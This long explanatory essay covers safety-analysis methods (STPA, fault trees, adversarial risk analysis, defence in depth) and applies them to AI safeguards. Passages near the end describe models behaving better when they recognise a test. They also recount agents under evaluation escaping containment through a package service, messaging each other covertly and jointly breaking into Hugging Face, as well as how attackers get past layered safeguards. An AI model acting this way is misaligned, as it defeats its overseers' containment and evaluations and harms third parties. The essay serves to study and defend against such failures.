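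With a related method, they checked whether companies' published safety frameworks and other public documents specify who has authority over which actions. They found a named controller with the authority to expand a model's deployment, but none with the authority to reduce it. They note that companies may have assigned this authority internally without publishing it. They had no operational data, so none of their findings shows that a particular company has the problem.

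The software around a model can also create hazards that testing the model alone would not reveal. *Who Analyses the Analyser* applies STPA to tools that use language models for safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, two documents that the tool attributes to different versions of the model, and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

Some steps are harder to apply to systems that learn their behaviour. An engineer can read the rule that tells an ordinary brake controller when to brake, but a trained neural network has no such written rule. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore reinterprets the steps for systems that learn by trial and error. Rismani and colleagues add a cause that analysts of fixed machines seldom consider: retraining or wider use can change what a model does faster than the company updates its safeguards.

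### STPA and fault trees on the same system

Leveson and Thomas report that many studies have compared STPA with fault trees and other traditional methods. In all of them, they write, STPA uncovered every scenario that the older methods did and many more, often involving software or no failure. They also say it cost much less. In some studies, analysts who did not know that the system had already had an accident found the cause only with STPA.

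These are strong claims from people who developed and teach the method. A longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily better, because some of the extra ones may be harmless or nearly impossible. The blind studies are more convincing, because the analysts' findings can be checked against a real accident. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mentions one by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, on a high-pressure coolant injection system. Still, finding the cause of one past accident doesn't show how many future ones a method would miss.

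*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes another comparison on a single system. Researchers applied STPA and the main assessments from ARP 4761, a standard safety process for civil aircraft. STPA identified hazards that the aircraft process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Fault trees are only one of several techniques in that process, so the comparison does not test them directly.

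A fault tree can include most of these causes once somebody has thought of them. For the medicine agent, "the deployment team doesn't learn of the wrong orders within a day" would be a valid basic event, but STPA's questions about timing and feedback make the analyst more likely to think of it. Some dangers are harder to fit into a tree. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees partly because a company might lose control of its AI gradually, without a clear triggering event.

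An advantage of fault trees is that they show which combinations of events are enough to cause the loss. The STPA scenario identifies the late report as a danger but doesn't establish whether pharmacists would have corrected the orders anyway. A company could use STPA to find the events and a fault tree to work out how they combine.

### Long lists without a ranking

The action "withdraw the model" produced six unsafe control actions, counting the two outside the table. At that rate, a company with 20 control actions would have 120 unsafe ones, and five causes for each would make 600 scenarios, so somebody has to decide which to deal with first.

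Leveson and Thomas reply that every result traces back to a loss, so the company can rank the losses and deal with the worst first. This helps when the losses differ, but all six unsafe ways to withdraw the medicine agent could harm patients, so ranking by loss gives them all the same priority.

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method, examines how each part or step could fail and ranks the failures. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 on scales that include how likely it is to occur, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies both FMEA and STPA to the development of text-to-image models, notes that STPA does not focus on likelihood. Analysts can add a ranking after STPA, and a guide from VTT, a Finnish research institute, includes an extension for doing so.

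Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their findings unranked. They argue that a ranking based on public information would look more precise than it was, and that a developer with incident records should rank the findings instead. This is a good reason for outsiders not to rank them, but it leaves the hardest part of the work to the developer.

Long lists also take time to produce. Mylius answers that a company can start with one loss and expand later. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, also co-wrote the report on this pilot. The finding also relies on hindsight, and it is easier to judge what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

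### Dependence on the analyst

Two competent analysts could draw different control structures for the same company and so find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this, but say the method at least records each judgement so that others can challenge it. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists.

A formal way to write loss scenarios may also help. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets one out, intended to guide beginners who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps. According to the handbook, the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but this completeness covers only the control actions in the diagram. If the analyst forgets to include the supplier that runs its own copy of the medicine agent, checking the four types will not reveal it.

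People who know the system can help fill in the diagram. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) asked participants to map the control structure around algorithms used by public bodies. Because STPA is complex, the participants did only this step, and their map informed a full analysis. This division of labour may be sensible, since omissions from the diagram carry through to every later step.

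### No probabilities

The company can't use STPA to estimate how likely patients are to be harmed. Defenders of the method reply that having a probability can be worse than having none. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They also cite the problem fault trees have with failure rates for software and people. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best method available for advanced AI, where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe.

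These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but some decisions still depend on likelihood. If the deployment team withdraws the medicine agent at the first complaint, it will rarely act too late, but it will sometimes cut hospitals off because of a false alarm. Waiting for 50 complaints would reduce false alarms but lead to more late withdrawals. STPA identifies both dangers, but to choose a threshold, the company needs at least a rough idea of how often complaints are false and how much harm each mistake would do.

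## Scenarios chosen by an adversary

To estimate how likely a failure is, a company will often start with how frequently it has happened before. This makes sense for recessions, because unemployment doesn't rise just because a bank has reduced its exposure to property prices. Past frequency is less reliable when an adversary causes the failure, because the adversary may respond to the company's defenses by attacking somewhere else, as a thief who finds the front door locked may try a window.

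The argument against relying on past frequencies has four steps:

1. An analyst who ranks scenarios by plausibility gives each one a probability, and keeps those probabilities the same when comparing possible defences.
2. An adversary chooses the scenario, often after seeing the defences.
3. The probability of each scenario therefore depends on the defences, including the measure that the analyst is evaluating.
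4. Probabilities from the time of the old defences can therefore favour the wrong measure.

The second step is the easiest to challenge, because some attackers can't see the defences, and others know only one method and will use it whatever the defender does.

### Two routes and two measures

Suppose attackers can break into a company's system by two routes. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 by route A and 0.5 by route B. In the company's records, 90% of attempts used A and 10% used B. The company can afford only one of two measures. Measure 1 cuts A's success rate to 0.1 and leaves B's unchanged, while measure 2 cuts both to 0.3.

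| | Success by A | Success by B | Average with the old weights | Success if attackers pick the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| Measure 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Measure 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

Attackers who see measure 1 will switch to route B and succeed half of the time. Against measure 2, they succeed 30% of the time whichever route they choose. With the old weights, measure 1 looks more than twice as good, because the attackers' success rate against it comes to only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14.

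If the company kept using the old weights after adopting measure 1, it would calculate a 0.09 chance that an attempt uses A and succeeds, compared with 0.05 for B. An attack by route A would still appear to be the most likely failure scenario, so the company might keep strengthening A while attackers used B.

Measure 2 can be the better choice even if some attackers keep using route A. It is better once more than half of all attempts use route B, which happens if about 44% of the attackers who used to choose A switch to B.

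*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), a report by the US National Academies, describes how the terrorists who destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 exploited a weak point. According to the report, they checked in their bomb in Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. The bag then passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection because each airport assumed it had been inspected at the start. The case shows that an attacker may avoid a well-defended airport by starting at a weaker one, though one case can't show what share of attackers would do so.

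### The dispute over terrorism risk

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the expected number of deaths from terrorist attacks using them. The ranking used an event tree with 17 stages. Twelve were choices by the terrorists, such as the target and how to spread the agent, and the other five were chances for the authorities to detect or stop the attack. Experts estimated a probability for every outcome at every stage, as they might for the failure of a reactor's valves and pumps.

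A committee of the National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the method in 2008. Its main objection, in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, was that the terrorists in the model did not respond to anything. If scientists discovered that an agent was far less deadly than they had thought, the model's terrorists would choose it just as often as before. The committee argued that the analysis should calculate the probability of each attack instead of taking it from experts in advance. To predict the terrorists' choices directly, an expert would have to work through their whole decision, and the committee saw no evidence that anyone had done so.

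The assessment was also of little use for comparing defences, because DHS had scaled the risks of the 28 agents to add up to 1. A detector that cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any of these figures. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the review with its own technical review. After the final version appeared, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", leaving DHS to decide which ones qualified.

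Other critics objected to a formula that DHS used more widely:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that the attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods based on this formula can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. In the two-route example, if the damage is the same for both routes, the formula gives A a score of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and B a score of 0.05, which makes B look hardly worth defending.

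*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to divide a limited budget among sites when the threat is chance and when it is a strategic attacker. In its model, the defender should respond to chance by concentrating money on the sites where it does the most good, and to an attacker by spreading money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Measure 1 is an example of concentrating and measure 2 of spreading. Neither policy divides money proportionally, which is the common practice.

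Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities to assess terrorism risk and argued that expected losses are a useful first indicator of it. Every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and they saw no fundamental difference in this respect between a terrorist attack and an earthquake. Experts could, for instance, judge how likely different attacks are from how hard each would be to carry out.

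This defence is stronger if the experts give new probabilities for each measure. Suppose they expect 90% of attackers to use route B once measure 1 is in place. The average success rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46, and the calculation correctly favours measure 2. The mistake in the example came from keeping the old weights, not from using probabilities. The defence still depends on whether experts can predict how attackers will respond.

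Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, doubt that experts can reliably predict which attacks are most likely. One reason is that attackers may react to the prediction. Suppose the defender ranks five attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker might avoid the top two because the defender is ready for them and the bottom two because they seem too hard, and so choose the third. The ranking would be wrong however carefully the experts had made it. Another attacker might trust the defender's analysis of which attack is most likely to succeed and choose that one, in which case even a random ranking would prove correct.

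Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides believe the first plan has a 0.6 probability of working and the second 0.3, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can either reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or reduce the deaths from each plan to 200,000.

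If the attacker has to decide without further information, he will choose the first plan, so the defender should concentrate on it. But suppose he can find out beforehand whether the first plan will work, and will try the second if it won't. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- **Defending against the first plan only:** 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- **Defending against both:** 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

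The defender's estimates of 0.6 and 0.3 were correct. The mistake was to assume that the attacker would choose knowing no more than the defender.

Past data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who has records of two types of attack, X and Y, but doesn't know which attackers were well trained:

| | Attack X succeeded | Attack Y succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
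| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Y works about twice as often as X for both groups. X looks more successful in the bottom row only because the elite attackers mostly used it. The defender sees only that row and concludes that X is the greater danger. If the defender strengthens its defences against X and pushes the attackers towards Y, their success rate will roughly double.

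Ezell's side of the debate suggested that intelligence analysts could account for what the terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that this may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't. That seems too strong as a general rule, since an analyst who expects some switching will often do better than one who expects none. Their examples are all invented, so they show that probabilities can mislead a defender but not how often they do.

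A later National Academies review, *The Path Forward*, kept the formula's three terms, telling DHS to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence while appreciating how complex each is for terrorism. A function is more flexible than a product of three separate numbers because it allows the threat to change when a defender reduces a vulnerability.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

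Attacker-defender optimisation replaces the experts' predictions with a calculation of what the attacker would do. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's description of the two-level version, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with that response in mind. If p(d, a) is the probability that attack a succeeds against defence d, the defender's choice is

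the d that minimises the largest value of p(d, a) over all attacks a

In the two-route example, the largest value is 0.5 for measure 1 and 0.3 for measure 2, so the defender chooses measure 2 without using the old weights.

The committee that reviewed the DHS assessment proposed a version with a third stage, in which the defender limits the damage after the attack. For example, a government might first choose which anthrax vaccine to stockpile. Terrorists see the stockpile and choose an attack, and the government then distributes the vaccine it has. The model needs estimates of the damage from every attack under every defence and of how much each response would reduce it, as well as both sides' budgets and technical limits. Ten possible defences and 20 possible attacks would require 200 damage estimates, not counting those for the responses.

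The model also requires an assumption about what the attacker wants. The committee assumed that terrorists try to maximise the same damage that the government tries to minimise. If they want something else, such as publicity, the damage should be lower than the model predicts.

The defender may also gain from secrecy. If the company could hide measure 1, attackers would keep choosing A and succeed only 10% of the time. Hiding measure 2 brings no such gain, because both routes are equally hard. The National Academies similarly argue that a defence is worth hiding if it would change the attacker's order of preference. The secret may not last, though, since attackers who keep failing by route A will eventually try B.

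Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, David Banks and other statisticians developed, drops the assumption that the defender knows how the attacker sees the choice. The analyst assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims, beliefs and resources, draws many hypothetical attackers from them, and works out what each would do. The analyst uses the share that choose each route as its probability, and recalculates it for every defence. One of the committee's proposals similarly generates many random versions of the game between attacker and defender and counts how often each decision is best.

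Suppose the company in the example expects attackers to misjudge the difference between the two routes, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.4. After measure 1, B's success rate is 0.4 higher than A's, so 84% of attackers correctly choose B and the average success rate is 0.44. Measure 2 is still better, and in this model it is better for errors of any size, because attackers who are even slightly better than a coin toss at spotting the weaker route choose B more than half the time.

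The method can use uncertain information about attackers, but someone has to supply the probabilities for the attackers' aims and beliefs. Experts may find it easier to say what a group wants and what resources it has than to predict its next attack. But they can't include a possibility they have never thought of, such as the attacker discovering a third route. The analysis can also become circular if attackers try to predict the defender's reasoning, because the defender then has to work out how the attackers expect the defender to reason.

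### Planning for the worst case

A defender could avoid modelling the attacker's beliefs by assuming that the attacker knows everything and always finds the best route. The committee called its optimisation model "very conservative" because it protects against the worst possible attacks, and considered this good management. However, the model is conservative only about the attacks on its list, since it can't protect against any left off it.

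Real attackers have limited knowledge, skill and money. Suppose 60% of the attackers in the two-route example know how to use only route A, while the rest can use either. Measure 1 then gives an average success rate of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26, which is lower than the 0.30 under measure 2. A company that assumed every attacker could switch routes would wrongly choose measure 2.

An extreme scenario can also make the worst-case rule useless for choosing between ordinary defences. Suppose a foreign intelligence service had a 0.9 success rate breaking into the system by a third route, whichever measure the company chose. The worst case would then be 0.9 under both measures, so the rule would give no reason to adopt either. It would favour a third measure that lowered this rate to 0.7 and left the rates for A and B unchanged, even if no intelligence service was interested in the company.

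The head of the U.S. National Counterproliferation Center raised a similar concern about terrorism in 2006 testimony cited by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He warned that a focus on technology alone can lead people to speculate about "nightmare scenarios" with no basis in reality. He thought the important questions were what actual adversaries intended and what they could do.

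Brown and Cox recommend a less extreme form of caution called robust optimisation. The defender sets a range of probabilities that seem possible and chooses the measure that does best under the least favourable of them. If the company is confident that no more than 40% of attempts would use B after measure 1, the highest average success rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26, and it should choose measure 1. If the share could be as high as 90%, that rate rises to 0.46 and measure 2 is better. The choice can therefore depend heavily on the range, which the defender still has to justify.

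They also suggest spending money on resilience, so that a system keeps working or recovers quickly after an attack. For an electricity grid, the important question is whether losing a substation would cause a blackout. Engineers can study that without predicting which substation terrorists will choose, and a fix that prevents the blackout also helps if a storm destroys the substation.

### Ranking routes by attacker effort

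A middle course is to rank routes by the effort an attacker would need to succeed, and start with the easiest. The defender doesn't have to predict how often attackers will use each route, and this ranking gives less weight to attacks that only a rich and expert group could carry out. Evaluators using the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, score an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires.

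In the two-route example, suppose that each attempt takes ten days and that attackers can keep trying, with the same chance of success each time. The average effort for one success is ten days divided by the success rate, or about 17 days for route A before the company adopts any measure. The result can change if an attempt by route B takes 100 days instead:

| | Easiest success if an attempt takes 10 days by either route | Easiest success if an attempt by B takes 100 days |
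|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 17 days (A) | 17 days (A) |
| Measure 1 | 20 days (B) | 100 days (A) |
| Measure 2 | 33 days (either) | 33 days (A) |

If the routes take equal effort per attempt, measure 2 is better, as in the worst-case analysis. If B takes much more effort, measure 1 is better because few attackers will find it worthwhile to switch.

A company can estimate the effort by hiring a red team, a group that plays the attackers, and recording how long the team takes to get in. The National Academies describe red teaming as a relatively cheap way for decision makers to learn what they have overlooked, but say it doesn't directly show them how to divide money between defences. Measuring effort helps somewhat with that decision, although a red team may be more skilled than most real attackers and less skilled than the best.

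Ranking routes by effort leaves out what attackers want. A group that wants a spectacular attack may pass over an easy target, so the defender also has to consider the damage each route could do. A quick route may also be less attractive if it carries a high risk of arrest. The committee thought even suicide attackers feared capture more than death.

The effort can also fall suddenly. An expert might take months to find a flaw in a program, but a stranger could use it in minutes once the expert has published instructions. A defender should therefore consider the effort needed both to discover a route and to copy it, and update the ranking when a method becomes public.

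### AI systems that recognise a test

A related problem arises when an AI system can tell that it is being tested. Developers use tests to estimate how a model will behave in use. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use. This can happen even if the model is not hostile, because training may have taught it to behave well in situations that resemble tests.

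Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests and in real use, it does something harmful 2% of the time. Each test then has a 0.1% chance of revealing the harmful behaviour, so a developer that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 37% chance of seeing none. If it saw none, the usual calculation would put the rate of harmful behaviour below 0.3% with 95% confidence, although the rate in use is 2%. Running more of the same tests would eventually reveal some harmful behaviour but would still understate the rate by a factor of 20. If the model recognised every test, the tests would never reveal the behaviour, however many the developer ran.

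The evidence so far suggests this is a practical concern. Researchers have found that leading language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, though not perfectly, and some models have written in their reasoning that they suspected a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they appeared to believe they were being tested. But recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, and there is no reliable general estimate of how much worse models behave in ordinary use.

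Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real tasks, and can monitor the model after release. Realistic tests help only if the model can't find some other clue that it is being tested, and monitoring may detect a harmful action only after it has happened.

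## How layered safeguards fail together

No single test or safeguard is reliable enough to trust alone, so developers usually put several safeguards between an AI model and a catastrophe. If one fails, another may still prevent the harm. This approach is called defence in depth, a term that comes from military strategy, according to the EA Forum's entry on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats defence in depth as a core principle of risk management.

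The AI developer in the fault tree has three layers of safeguards on its service: refusal, an output filter and account monitoring. Each fails with a probability of 0.1, so if the failures are independent, all three fail with a probability of 0.001. If the layers tend to fail together, multiplying their probabilities understates the risk.

Layered safeguards might fail together for several reasons, one of which is a shared cause. If the model and the filter were both trained on the same examples of what counts as dangerous, both may miss a danger that those examples leave out.

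One safeguard's failure can also cause another to fail. Suppose account monitoring works by counting how often the filter blocks a user. When the filter misses dangerous answers, there are no blocks to count, so monitoring might then fail 80% of the time. The probability that all three layers fail becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008, eight times the original figure.

An adversary can also look for a path through all the layers. A lock with three ten-position dials has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right position, a thief can solve the dials separately in at most 30 tries. Layers likewise give much less protection against someone who can tell which layer stopped an attempt. Attacker-defender models can represent this kind of search, which can't be captured by multiplying average failure rates.

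### The beta-factor model

Engineers developed a simple way to allow for shared causes, the beta-factor model, for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. It splits the failure probability of each component, Q, into two parts. A share β comes from a cause that disables every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one component. For three components,

probability that all three fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

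Suppose that β is 0.1, so a tenth of each safeguard's 0.1 failure probability comes from one shared cause. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.01, and each safeguard has a 0.09 probability of failing by itself. The probability that all three fail is about 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107. Adding the 0.002 probability that someone steals the model's weights gives a top event probability of about 0.013, compared with about 0.003 if the safeguards failed independently.

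| Share of failures from the common cause (β) | All three safeguards fail | Top event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.102 |

Even a β of 0.01 doubles the probability that all three safeguards fail. A β of 0.1 also reverses the recommendation based on the original tree. In that tree, theft contributed twice as much risk as safeguard failure, but with a β of 0.1, safeguard failure contributes more than five times as much as theft.

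A fourth safeguard that also fails one time in ten may not help much if it has the same weakness as the other three. It would lower the probability that all of them fail from 0.0107 to 0.0101. A safeguard with the same failure rate but without that weakness would lower it to 0.0011. A developer may therefore gain more from adding one safeguard without the shared weakness than from adding several with it.

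The model also changes what the developer should conclude from a near miss. If refusal and the filter have both failed, monitoring has about a 60% chance of failing too, rather than 10%, because two failures together suggest that the shared cause is present.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats either every layer or none. More detailed versions allow for a cause that defeats two layers out of three, but they need more data. Nuclear analysts estimate β from records of failures at many plants, and 0.1 is a common starting assumption for equipment such as pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records for AI safeguards, so the 0.1 in this example is only an illustration.

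Nuclear accidents show how badly the assumption of independence can fail. The tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 left only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators working. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing, independent of the others, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been less than one in 80 billion. Some of the lost generators were not flooded themselves but stopped working because the electrical equipment they needed was flooded.

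### One fact that defeats every layer

In the fault tree, a shared cause is a minimal cut set with one event. To look for such causes, the analyst can ask what single fact, if true, would defeat every layer. It helps to list what each safeguard depends on and look for anything that appears more than once:

| What the safeguards share | Fact that would defeat all three |
|---|---|
| A list of dangerous subjects | The list omits a subject that is dangerous |
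| Staff who can switch them off | An employee gives the group an account without safeguards |
| A computer system that runs them | The system crashes and the model keeps answering |
| One entrance to the model | The group finds another entrance, such as an internal test version |

The original tree omitted all four. The analyst can find them without a value for β, and the developer can remove some of them with little effort, for instance by making the model stop answering whenever its safeguards stop running.

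The same reasoning applies to much larger systems. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction is the product of three probabilities: that a catastrophe starts, that it becomes global once it has started, and that it then kills everyone or prevents recovery. Multiplying them is valid even if the layers are not independent, because each probability after the first assumes that the previous layers have failed.

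Another EA Forum page notes that halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to divide the budget among all three layers. They also warn about conditions, such as bad global governance, that would not themselves cause extinction but would weaken the defences. If bad governance doubled both the probability that a catastrophe starts and the probability that it then becomes global, it would quadruple the risk of extinction.

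### The experiment with 27 programs

A developer might have separate teams build each safeguard, hoping to avoid shared weaknesses. Software engineers had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program and the computer accepts the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently.

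Researchers asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran every program on another million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded in 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together in two of the tests.

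Some pairs of programs gave no extra protection. Program 20 failed on all 323 tests that program 8 failed. By contrast, program 24 failed 260 tests, and none of the nine programs from the other university failed on any of them. All 27 students had worked separately, so knowing that was not enough to predict which programs would fail together.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its results. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Having the same teachers does not explain these mistakes, because the common faults examined appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the ones that many people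 make.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other programs, and they did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Programs 3 and 20 failed together 325 times, where independence would predict two, but that was still only about a third as often as program 20 failed by itself.

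Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this approach again. Versions written by one language model might well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, but someone would have to measure this.

### Evidence on AI safeguards

The question matters for AI safety because many safeguards are language models, and some have similar training data. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far seven alignment techniques (methods meant to stop AI systems from causing harm) share seven ways of failing. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, using several would be no safer than using one. Comparing techniques this way can reveal a shared weakness, but estimating β would also require data on how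 often that weakness causes failures.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens overall protection. The 2026 edition reports progress, but finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate and that protection against the worst attacks has improved slowly. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a diagram of the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice can cover the holes in another. This protection fails when a shared cause puts a hole in the same place in every slice.

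Attackers may succeed often because the layers share a weakness or simply because each layer is weak. Three independent layers that each fail 80% of the time all fail together 51% of the time. To tell the difference, an evaluator could run each layer separately on the same 1,000 attempts and record which ones it would stop. If each layer misses 100 and the layers fail independently, about one attempt should get past all three. If ten do, the layers probably share a weakness. The result would apply only to the kinds of attempt in the sample. There seems to be no published estimate of β for the safeguards of a real AI service.

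One obvious shared cause of failure is the decision to publish a model's weights. This removes both the developer's filter and its account monitoring, because users can run the model on their own computers. The 2026 edition notes that there are fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard and monitor such a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running the agents to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet.

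Two reports in August 2026 explained much of what had happened. One was OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

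Suppose the top event is that agents under evaluation break into another company. This requires four things: the agents try to do it, they can reach the internet, the other company's defences fail, and nobody stops them in time.

The agents had a reason to try, because many of their tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

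The agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used it to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. At Hugging Face, they used login credentials that users had accidentally made public and exploited flaws in the company's systems.

The safeguards on OpenAI's side were in this state:

| Safeguard | State | Reason |
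|---|---|---|
| Filters, standing instructions and review of risky actions used in OpenAI's products | Absent | OpenAI ran the evaluation without them |
| Training to stay within the task | Failed | Agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds but joined in |
| Barrier between agents and the internet | Failed | Agents exploited flaws in the package service |
| Barrier between one agent and another | Failed | Agents left messages in the same package service |
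| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Mostly absent | OpenAI had concentrated it on internal coding work |
| Security alerts | Partly worked | Alerts came before and after the attack, but none stopped it |

No single cause explains the whole table. OpenAI ran the evaluation without the product safeguards so that it could measure the models' full ability. That aim was reasonable, but the choice removed several layers at once and left containment to barriers that depended heavily on the package service. When that service failed, the agents could both reach the internet and cooperate.

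The agents' decisions to break the rules also had a common cause, so they were not independent. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of one experimental model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Among 533 agents that were already using the message board, over 90% joined soon after the attack began.

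One success also led to the next, because agents shared what they found. In OpenAI's account, the agents overcame obstacles over days and kept what they had learned. This suggests that attackers can defeat independent controls one at a time, although OpenAI argues that they "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls". Independent controls are still better than dependent ones, but defenders also need to notice the first breach and act before the next.

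### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to do that:

- **26 May:** By this date, agents had used the package service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission at around this time.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the evaluation. They advised that there was no need to stop it.
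- **5 July:** The package service had crashed, and staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack the next day, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

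Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that in early July, leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the messages between agents meant. The organisation had the information, but the people who could have stopped the evaluation did not receive it in a form that led them to act. In STPA, this would be classed as missing feedback.

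### What remained in doubt

OpenAI says its product safeguards would have made a large difference. In experiments after the incident, its usual instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more. It also says its new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI had an interest in finding that its safeguards work. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff investigated the 27 June alert and let the evaluation continue.

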